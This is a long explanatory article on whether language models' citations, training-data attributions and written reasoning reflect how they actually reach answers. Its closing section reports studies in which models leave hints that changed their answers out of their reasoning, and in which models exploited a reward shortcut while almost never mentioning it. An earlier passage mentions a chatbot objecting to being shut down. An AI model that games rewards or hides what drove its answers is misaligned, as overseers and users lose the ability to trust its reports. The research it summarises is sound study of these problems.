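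The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are for passages that were relevant but uncited. Command R+ reached 57% for the same kind of passage. The two studies differ in model, prompt, choice of phrase and scoring, so it isn't clear what explains the gap.

Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model cites the same passage when nobody has planted anything in it, a comparison the original lacked. This matters a lot for passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. If any citation of the passage counts, the rate is 79% to 90% with planted words and 100% without them. The researchers selected those passages because the model cited them, so the high rate with planted words isn't alarming in itself. When only citations attached to the claim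 itself count, the rate falls to between 11% and 20%. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted phrase, so their 55% probably doesn't have this fault.

These experiments show that models choose citations partly by matching words, but not that the answers came from memory. Qwen2.5-7B may well have read Ledger's name in the article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer only from the passages might be following its instructions. They didn't check the cases by hand to see how often this happens.

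### Changing a fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues tested where the answers themselves came from. In their replacement test, they changed a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. If the model kept the original number when they asked again, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

For example, they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote the correct date, 1037, and cited two of the passages. When they changed the date of the first iPhone, the same model wrote that Apple released it on "June 29, 1967", which is wrong, although the citation is faithful.

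They used 800 questions for each of six models, five of them different sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Model | Weights | Claims from memory | Share of those with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% |

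The two smallest models cited sources much less often than the others, wherever the claim came from. The other four cited sources for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. So a reader can't tell from a citation whether a claim came from the passages or from memory. Larger Qwen models relied on memory more, but model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama relied on memory at nearly double the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

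The rates depend heavily on how far the new date is from the true one. Qwen2.5-7B drew 4.6% of its claims from memory when the researchers moved dates by only 2 to 5 years, 8.2% with the standard change of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% with a change of 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an impossible date shows good judgement and may have read the passages carefully. The smallest change is therefore the best guide to ordinary use, and even the larger Qwen2.5-14B drew only 8.5% of its claims from memory under that change.

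In the standard test, about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's answers included an objection to the information in the context. For example, when asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed too high and might be a mistake. Abbas and colleagues counted answers with such objections as coming from the context. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20%.

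An earlier version of the experiment gave much higher rates because the researchers had changed the text of the passages but not the titles. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" now gave the year as 2029, a model could still read 2016 in the title, and the experiment would wrongly count its answer as coming from memory. The researchers discovered this when people labelled a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels, and 15 of the 18 disagreements between the two sets of labels had this cause. Correcting it cut the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. To avoid this mistake, a bank testing its own assistant would have to change the 40% limit in every heading, summary and footnote.

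The experiment could also miss some reliance on memory. When the passages are correct, they agree with what the model remembers, and either could be enough to produce the answer, which is the overdetermination problem again. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, and for 191 of those it switched to the false number when the passages changed. The passages can therefore override its memory, but the model may still have relied on memory when the two agreed.

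The test works only when the answer and the passages share a number. About 70% of the answers to these factual questions met that condition, but only about one in six did on another set of questions that called for long explanations. The researchers also discarded about a fifth of the cases they tested because the new answer contained both numbers or neither. The results may not carry over to long reports or to a judgement such as a loan refusal. The experiment also did not include any of the large commercial models. However, the test requires only editing the passages and reading the answer, so any company that supplies its own documents can run it on a model it rents.

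### Can software spot an answer from memory?

Changing every fact and asking again is too slow for daily use, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a warning sign that is quicker to compute. They compared ten ways of scoring how likely a claim was to have come from the model's memory, and judged each by its AUROC. This is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen claim from memory a higher score than a randomly chosen claim from the context. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

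| Method | What it measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment checker | Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing one passage | 0.61 |
| Sentence comparison | Effect of removing all passages on the whole sentence | 0.70 |
| Token comparison | Effect of removing all passages on the disputed number | 0.79 |

The token comparison runs the model twice, with and without the passages. For the Seljuk claim, it compares only the probability the model gives the year. If that probability is already high without the passages, they add little, and the claim seems to come from what the model learned in training. Scoring the whole sentence works less well because it averages the year with about a dozen other tokens that don't show whether the model used the passages.

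Deleting passages helped only a little. ContextCite, which the researchers ran on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 masks per claim, scored 0.51, no better than guessing. ContextCite is designed to measure how much each passage contributes to an answer, so this result isn't a fair test of the method as a whole. But a bank can't treat a low ContextCite score as proof that a claim came from memory.

Abbas and colleagues argue that entailment checkers were bound to fail, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this experiment, because after the edit no passage agreed with the claims from memory. In all 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's cases, the passages gave a different number from the claim, and the checker did not flag the mismatch. A better checker would have caught these contradictions and scored well here,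 but it still couldn't detect answers from memory once the passages were correct again.

Even the best method isn't accurate enough for most uses. Its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.76 when the researchers told it which number in the answer to check, but fell to 0.67 when it had to check every number. For all six models, more than half of the claims it flagged were false alarms, no matter how few it flagged. A hospital might accept that if a missed case did far more harm than an unnecessary check, but most users would soon ignore the warnings.

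The method also can't reliably show whether a model used the passages for a claim it could have made without them. Qwen2.5-7B could have made 220 of the claims without the passages, but only 13% of those came from memory in the experiment. Among those 220 claims, the token comparison's AUROC was only 0.65.

### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to find out what makes it add a citation. Their instructions told the model to cite the document only for information it had taken from it. Their method of copying activations between runs is called activation patching. They took one component's activations from a run with a document that says Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and put them into a run with an irrelevant document. Then they checked whether the model became more inclined to write "[", which opens a citation, instead of a full stop.

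They measured the inclination as the model's score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop, and called this difference $D$. The effect of a patch is then

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component raises $D$ from −4 to −2, the effect is 2/8 = 0.25, so the component restores a quarter of the model's preference for citing.

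The decision whether to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. In its first layer, the model processes "Uganda" in the document, and later components pass the result on to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, copying the activation at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt citing. The activation seems to mark the name as also appearing in the document.

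Van Dort and Heuss found that the representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences on whether the model cited a document. We would expect this representation to be central if the model cited the document because it had used it. The researchers conclude that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

They also found that they could change how often the model cited while barely affecting its answers. Increasing the output of the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations. Reducing the output of the components most necessary for citing to 60% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. So a developer could make a model cite more often without making it rely more on its sources.

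The evidence that citing is separate from answering is suggestive but incomplete. The researchers didn't trace how the model produced "Kampala", so it may have taken the answer from the document every time. In the later layers, signals about citing do gather at the answer's position. The irrelevant documents also changed both the country and the city, so a document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would better test whether the country's name alone is enough to prompt a citation. The researchers studied only one model, mostly with a single document and a one-fact question.

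### Comparing citations with measured influence

Some models can also answer questions about recordings and videos. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the parts that such models cite are the parts that affect their answers. They kept each answer fixed and hid the cited parts, replacing video with black frames, sound with silence and text with blanks. They measured how much less probable the answer became, compared with hiding the same number of parts at random.

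OmniTrace picks the influential parts from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It adds up the attention from a sentence to each second of a recording or each passage of a document, across the last third of the model's layers. This requires no extra runs. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model used to develop OmniTrace, hiding the parts it picked had 77% to 96% of the effect of hiding those picked by leave-one-out.

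When asked for citations, this model gave at least one valid source in 82% of its answers about documents, 38% of those about audio and 31% of those about video. Where it did cite audio, hiding the parts that OmniTrace picked did 3.1 times as much damage as hiding the parts the model cited. The damage was 1.7 times as much for documents and equal for video. Of the 120 audio answers with a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions, so those citations were plainly not reports of any source. Asking for citations also cut the model's accuracy on video questions from 72% to 55%.

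The cited parts still mattered more than random ones. For documents, the citations also did better when tested on single sentences, which is how readers use them. Hiding the passage cited for a sentence affected that sentence almost as much as hiding the passage OmniTrace chose (0.35 against 0.38 on the paper's scale), and it affected the rest of the answer less. So some of these citations do reflect what the model used, though a reader can't tell which.

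On audio, the other two models both cited parts that mattered less than those OmniTrace picked, but on videos and documents, one of them, MiniCPM-o 4.5, cited parts that mattered more. OmniTrace worked poorly on that model's document answers until Yan and colleagues trained it on results from hiding parts of the input. Reading attention therefore can't replace testing each new model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had seen the same problem with text, where attention worked nearly as well as ContextCite for one model and badly for another.

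### Training models to cite what they used

If influence can be measured, developers can reward a model for citing influential passages. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score each citation by running the model with parts of the context removed. For a statement $r$ and a set of cited sentences $E$, they calculate

$$\text{necessity} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

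$$\text{sufficiency} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

Necessity is leave-one-out applied to all the cited sentences together, so it is high if the statement becomes much less probable when they are removed. Sufficiency is high if the statement stays probable when the cited sentences are the only context. The reward is the sum of the two, which simplifies to $\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$, where $r$ is the statement, $E$ is the set of cited sentences and $C$ is the full context.

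In the bank's example, citing only clause 4.2 gives a reward of zero, because the sentence about the 40% limit has a probability of 94% both with the clause alone and with everything except the clause. Citing both the clause and the summary gives log 0.95 − log 0.10, or 2.25. The reward therefore favours citing every copy of a fact. If the assistant could state the limit without the context, the probability would be high whatever the context contained, and every possible citation would give a reward close to zero.

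SelfCite uses the reward in two ways. It can have the model write ten possible citations for each statement and keep the best one, or it can train the model to prefer those better citations to its original ones, so that it no longer has to write ten. The training needs no human labels, but it needs a safeguard because, without one, the model learned to cite longer stretches of text and its citations became less precise.

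Chuang and colleagues combined the two approaches to train a model with 8 billion weights that could already cite, raising its citation score from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. Claude's citation feature, running on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81.3 on the same test. The scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so they show that rewarding influence improves support but don't measure whether the citations became more faithful. Replacing facts in the documents and testing the model both before and after training would check this more directly.

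SelfCite also changes the citation more than the answer. When it picks the best of ten citations, it leaves the statement unchanged, even if the model made that statement from memory. Wallat and colleagues suggest that in such a case a faithful model should either attribute the information to its own memory or leave out the citation.

Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to fix its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had built from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. Two changed their citations in response to planted words about as often as the original Qwen2.5-7B. The third, R-Search, did so slightly more often, but the difference was clear on only one of the four sets of questions. The experiment could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them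 search, as they had been trained to do.

Khan and Bhuyan propose planting words during training and penalising the model whenever those words influence its citation. This would take few resources, but the model might learn only to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage. Developers would have to test it with a different kind of edit to find out.

### If the reader can check the source

A reliable encyclopedia is good evidence that Berlin is the capital of Germany, whether or not the model read the article before answering. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim if it agrees with the claim but did not lead the model to make it. Someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true, and finds it in the cited source, has little need for the model to have used that source.

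*ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether an answer is correct, whether its citations match the expected sources, and whether removing a source changes the answer or the citations. Readers can often check the first two by looking things up, but they can't judge the third by reading.

Faithfulness matters more when people check a few citations and trust the rest, as they do in practice. According to Abbas and colleagues, Mallen and colleagues found in 2023 that models remember popular subjects well enough but fail on rare ones. If a model answers from memory, the well-known claims a reader checks may all be right, while an obscure one with an equally convincing link is wrong. A model that works from its documents is more likely to get both right, provided the documents are correct.

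Faithfulness also matters when citations are hard to check. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples, because the documents are complex and deciding whether one supports a claim can require an expert. A doctor who can't quickly decide may take the citation as a sign that the model worked from the document.

The loan applicant wants to know whether clause 4.2 is why the bank refused the loan. Checking the source doesn't help, because the answer isn't in the policy.

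## Can an answer be traced to its training data?

Citation features cover only the text in a model's context, so if a loan assistant learned in training to refuse people with heavy debts, no citation will show where it learned this. The knowledge stored in a model's weights, called parametric memory, comes from billions of training documents, and the weights don't record which document contributed what.

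When people say that an answer "came from" a training document, they may mean that the document contains the same words, that it resembles the answer, or that the model would have answered differently without it. Software can find shared words and resemblance by comparing texts. Showing that the document changed the answer requires retraining the model without it or estimating what that retraining would do.

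### Finding the same words

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest of them, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all the training text for every answer would take far too long. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sorts the text in advance. The software treats each position in the text as the start of an entry that runs on from there, and puts the entries in alphabetical order in a list called a suffix array. Entries that begin with the same phrase are next to each other, so the software can find a phrase by checking the middle entry, discarding the half of the list that can't contain the phrase, and repeating. About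 42 such steps reduce 4.6 trillion entries to one.

The software doesn't know in advance how long a match will be. It therefore looks up the whole remainder of the answer, starting from a given token. The training data almost never contains all of that text, but the search still ends where the text would belong in the list. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with it, so a single search finds the longest match from that token. OLMoTrace runs these searches in parallel and then processes the results:

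1. It drops matches that lie inside longer ones, and doesn't let a match run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and picks the lowest results, which favours long matches and rare words.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
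4. It merges overlapping matches, and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword formula that gives more credit for sharing rare words.

For answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took about 4.5 seconds.

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace shows "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. A common sentence may appear in thousands of documents, but OLMoTrace shows only ten, and any of them may go on to contradict the sentence. In an early test, a person rated the top document's relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.9.

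A missing match doesn't prove much either, because small changes can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival tool on passages of 7 tokens but far worse on passages longer than 15. Each new name broke the match, leaving short pieces that many programs share.

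### Finding similar text

A similarity search can find a source that uses different words from the answer. It typically represents each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the answer's.

Guide Labs offers a search of this kind in Clarity, a chatbot platform that it opened to invited users in June 2026. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) says that when a user clicks on part of an answer, a panel shows which chunks of the training data are "most similar" to it. Clarity runs on a version of the company's model Steerling-8B. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* says the search for that model covers 11 billion chunks of text, or 1.35 trillion tokens.

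Guide Labs also made a stronger claim when it released the model in February. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), it said users could trace an output to the training data that "drove the output". Its technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes the feature more accurately as "training data (similarity) attribution", which finds training data that the output resembles. A similarity search doesn't test whether that data influenced the output.

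Similar activations inside the model might still help identify which training documents influenced an answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this idea in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one, and then looked for documents whose last-layer activations were similar to the question's. This method was poor at finding the right documents. Guide Labs may compare passages in a better way, but outsiders can't easily check because the company's free software package, *Steerling*, doesn't directly support tracing to training data.

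### Estimating what would change without a document

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how an answer would change if a training document counted slightly more or less. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the influence of a document $z$ as

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

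- $\theta$ is the list of the model's weights.
- $f$ is the quantity to explain, such as the logarithm of the answer's probability. Its gradient, $\nabla f$, lists how fast $f$ rises as each weight increases.
- $L(z, \theta)$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the document. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers it, which is the opposite of $\nabla L$.
- $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, shrinks changes to weights that the other documents hold firmly in place.

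A positive score means the document makes the answer more likely. If the model was trained on $N$ documents, removing this one should lower $f$ by about $\mathcal{I}(z)/N$.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large model. $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 8 billion weights gives it 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers also need a gradient for every training document they want to score. And the formula assumes that training has reached the single best setting of the weights, but developers normally stop earlier, and many settings may be equally good.

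Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately and builds its part of $H$ from two much smaller tables. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, although they could search only a fraction of the training text. In one test, they looked for the sources of an answer in which a chatbot objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay.

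### An exact match with less influence

The differences between these methods are easiest to see in a model with only two weights. Suppose it writes, without any policy in its context, "Debt payments should not exceed 40% of income." Let the gradient of the answer's log-probability be $(2, 1)$, and let $H$ have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The other documents therefore hold the first weight in place four times as firmly as the second. Three training documents might score as follows:

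| Training document | $\nabla L$ | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| A glossary that contains the exact sentence | $(-1, -0.1)$ | 0.6 |
| A set of past loan decisions, with refusals above 40% | $(-0.4, -1)$ | 1.2 |
| An article on the same topic that argues for a 50% limit | $(0.8, 0.2)$ | −0.6 |

The glossary's influence is $-(2 \times \frac{-1}{4} + 1 \times \frac{-0.1}{1}) = 0.6$. OLMoTrace would find the glossary, and a similarity search might well return the article, which made the answer less likely. The loan decisions have twice the glossary's influence, although they don't contain the sentence. Leaving out $H$ would reverse that order, giving 2.1 for the glossary and 1.8 for the loan decisions.

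In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, which allowed them to search all 365 million passages the model had trained on. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, which measures similarity of meaning, on about 5,400 facts. To measure influence without retraining from scratch, they trained the model for one more step on a passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

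| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar (influence) | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model's answer. Some of TrackStar's passages suggest that the model's answers were guesses. For example, the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu. Other passages look like plain errors, such as a podcast advertisement ranked first for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

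### Training again without the documents

An extra training step shows what adding a passage does, but influence scores estimate what would happen if the model were trained without it. To test the scores directly, researchers remove some documents, retrain the model and compare the actual change with the predicted one. They often repeat this with many random groups of documents and report the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means the predictions are no better than chance.

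*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports the best result by this measure. Its method works backwards through the training run, one update at a time, instead of approximating $H$, and calculates how a small change in each document's importance would have affected the final model. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on Gemma-2B, a finished model with about 2 billion weights, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on a smaller set of examples. When they removed a random 1% of those examples and retrained, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while EK-FAC and TRAK, another established method, did no better than guessing.

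Explaining one answer with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as the training run itself. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computing needed to explain many answers by measuring combinations of them together. So far they have tried this on a language model with only 92 million weights. MAGIC also predicts what would happen in a repeat of one particular training run, with the same starting weights and the same order of documents.

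That restriction matters a lot. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of about 30,500 updates, the numbers in MAGIC's calculation grew so large that 45% of the scores were unusable. After they capped these numbers, the scores' correlation with retraining results was only about 0.2, which could easily be chance. Over stretches of 100 updates, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. But when they changed the random seed or the training settings, the ranking of individual blocks of text was almost unrelated to the earlier one, so a passage's influence seems to have depended largely on the particular training run.

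Whole categories of text gave steadier results. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples from a stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of text at random.

Another way to test a method is to remove the documents it ranks highest and see whether the model forgets the fact. Yu and colleagues used an existing test described in *TRAK* (2023). Researchers fine-tune a model on article abstracts and test it on the facts it gets right only after fine-tuning. Removing the documents EK-FAC ranked highest and retraining cut accuracy on these facts by 30%, compared with 8% for TRAK.

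Yu and colleagues found two reasons for the weak results. The standard methods average over a whole document, although only a few words may state the fact. They also give little weight to words the model already predicts with confidence, which often include the fact it has learned. Correcting the second problem raised TRAK's figure to 40%, and correcting both raised EK-FAC's to 46%. The uncorrected methods can also be misled by documents that are phrased like the question but are about something else. When Yu and colleagues added such documents, TRAK almost entirely stopped finding the right ones.

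In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with and without the sentences that could have taught them a fact. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, they removed every sentence that mentions both names and some that mention only one. With Wikipedia as the training text, accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The drop was small partly because removing one fact's sentences also removed wrong answers to other questions. But the model evidently got some facts right without a sentence linking the two names.

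They then took the facts that the model had learned only when it had those sentences, and checked whether influence functions could find the sentences. At best, 26% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both names, or 35% with a different training text. With one of the methods, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one name. These may not all be mistakes, since many sentences about France alone could make "France" a more likely answer. The methods did better on grammar, where up to 86% of the top sentences contained the relevant construction.

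These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and influence scores may work better or worse on large ones. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence scores for language models only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data.

### Checking facts, finding faults and paying authors

A word-for-word match is often enough to check a fact. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model writes that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace finds the phrase in the model's training data, and the user can usually open the document and see which website it came from. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model learned the fact from that page. But a common mistake will also match many documents.

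A developer looking for the cause of bad behaviour needs a measure of influence. But according to *Concept Influence*, standard influence functions tend to select training data that resembles the output rather than data that causes the behaviour. The paper proposes tracing a pattern in the model's activations, such as one for flattery, instead of a single answer. Developers can check any method by removing the suspect data and retraining, which is practical for fine-tuning.

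Tracing can also uncover mistakes in how answers were graded. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 answers that their test had marked wrong and found training passages that supported 28.5% of them. Many of these answers were correct. For instance, one answer gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as actor, but the answer key accepted only "comedian".

Paying rights holders is the hardest use of tracing to get right. A developer could set aside a small sum for each answer and divide it among training documents. Paying for word-for-word matches would reward websites that copied an article as much as the newspaper that wrote it, and using similarity instead would reward text that may have had no effect on the answer.

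Influence comes closest to measuring a document's contribution, but it undervalues information that many documents repeat. If a thousand sites carry the same report, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each would earn almost nothing. Because of the instability that Lee and colleagues found, a second training run on the same documents could also lead to payments to different authors. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to unfair compensation, and Yu and colleagues urge caution in using current methods for copyright and credit. Payments to whole collections, such as a newspaper's archive, might be more stable, because Lee and colleagues got steadier results for categories of text. None of these studies tested that on real publishers' work.

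### When the training data is secret

An author who wants to know whether a commercial chatbot learned from their book usually can't use any of these methods, because most developers don't publish their training data. Liu and colleagues say OLMoTrace could work for any model, but only if whoever runs it has all of that data. Influence functions need the model's weights as well. Many companies release the weights but not the training text, so outsiders still can't search it.

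If the bank rents its assistant's model, it too can trace only the data it supplied itself. Seekr's *Training data attribution*, for example, describes a tool the company sells that links a fine-tuned model's answers to examples from the fine-tuning data and rates each example's influence as high, medium or low. If the assistant learned to refuse indebted applicants from the bank's past decisions, such a tool might reveal it. But if the assistant learned this earlier, from the developer's data, the bank would have to ask the developer to search that data and could not check that the search was complete.

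## Do a model's stated reasons match how it decided?

A bank that can't search the developer's training data can still ask the assistant why it recommended refusal, and it will nearly always get a reason, usually a fluent one. To test whether such reasons are faithful, researchers change something that affects the model's answer and check whether the stated reasons reflect it. Models often leave out what changed their answer, but they do this much less often when a task is too hard to solve without writing out the steps.

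### What users can read

Someone who asks a chatbot "Why did you say that?" gets a self-explanation written after the answer. It therefore can't have caused the answer, and is at best an accurate report of how the model chose it.

Most current models also write a chain of thought, which can affect the answer that follows. But customers of the large commercial services can't read this raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, but developers can get a summary written by a different model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe similar arrangements. People can read the full reasoning of models they run on their own computers, such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI lets anyone download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass on that reasoning.

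| Model | Raw reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Not available | Available, but off by default on newer models |
| OpenAI's hosted models, including GPT-6.2 Astra | Not available | On request |
| Gemini 3 and 2.5 | Not available | On request |
| gpt-oss | Available | Not needed |

Anthropic says it returns only summaries to prevent misuse. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in their answers.

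Customers pay for the full reasoning, so they can at least see how long it was. OpenAI says it usually runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI's own sample summary includes a consideration that had no visible effect on the answer. The question is "What is the capital of France?", and the summary describes it as straightforward and mentions a plan to add a hint of the city's charm. The answer is "The capital of France is Paris."

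### Planting a hint

Suppose a loan officer types "I'd turn this one down" above a borderline application. The assistant, which would otherwise have recommended approval, recommends refusal and gives the applicant's debts as the reason. A faithful explanation would mention the officer's remark.

Researchers test for this in four steps:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
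2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They count how often its reasoning mentions the hint in those cases.

This kind of test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks, with prompts that either included solved examples whose right answer was always "(A)" or had the user suggest a wrong answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations for biased answers that the researchers read, only one mentioned the bias. The others argued for the wrong answer on its merits. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) says the models were rationalising answers that came from "superficial cues in the prompt". This is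 a form of post-rationalisation in which the model finds reasons, rather than sources, to support an answer it reached another way.

Those models wrote reasoning only because the prompt told them to. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they used six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, while others gave information the model arguably shouldn't have used, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a system. The researchers corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

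When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint was an answer obtained without authorisation, the rates were 41% and 19%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. These rates cover only answers that a hint had changed, so they don't mean that three quarters of Claude's reasoning was false.

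The same team also tried to fix the problem by rewarding Claude for correct answers on difficult problems, where useful reasoning should help. Claude mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks with a planted shortcut that earned a high score without solving the problem. The models learned to use the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

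Reasoning models still seem to do better than the models before them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. That test used only one kind of hint, a user's opinion.

### Hint tests in 2026

The newest hint tests tend to use models with downloadable weights because outsiders can read everything those models write. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how such a model may mention the hint in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. *Lie to Me* cites work by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that the reasoning may be more faithful than the visible output. Anyone who reads only the answer may therefore get the less faithful account. The bank's letter could have this problem, because it would be based on the assistant's final recommendation.

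*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026) adds that the result depends on how a preference reaches the model. A single faithfulness rate for a model can therefore mislead. The bank would have to test the officer's remark both in the typed instruction and in the notes on the file, because the assistant might mention the remark when it appears in one place but not the other.

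None of this shows how often GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 fail to mention a hint. Outsiders can plant hints in those models' questions, but they see only a summary of the reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, they can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out. Only the companies can run the test properly on their leading models.

Rates from different studies aren't comparable either, because a judge, usually another language model, has to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a work called *Measuring faithfulness depends on how you measure*. A strict judge might require the reasoning to give the hint as a cause, while a lenient one might accept any reference to it, including "the officer's view is noted, but I will assess the file independently".

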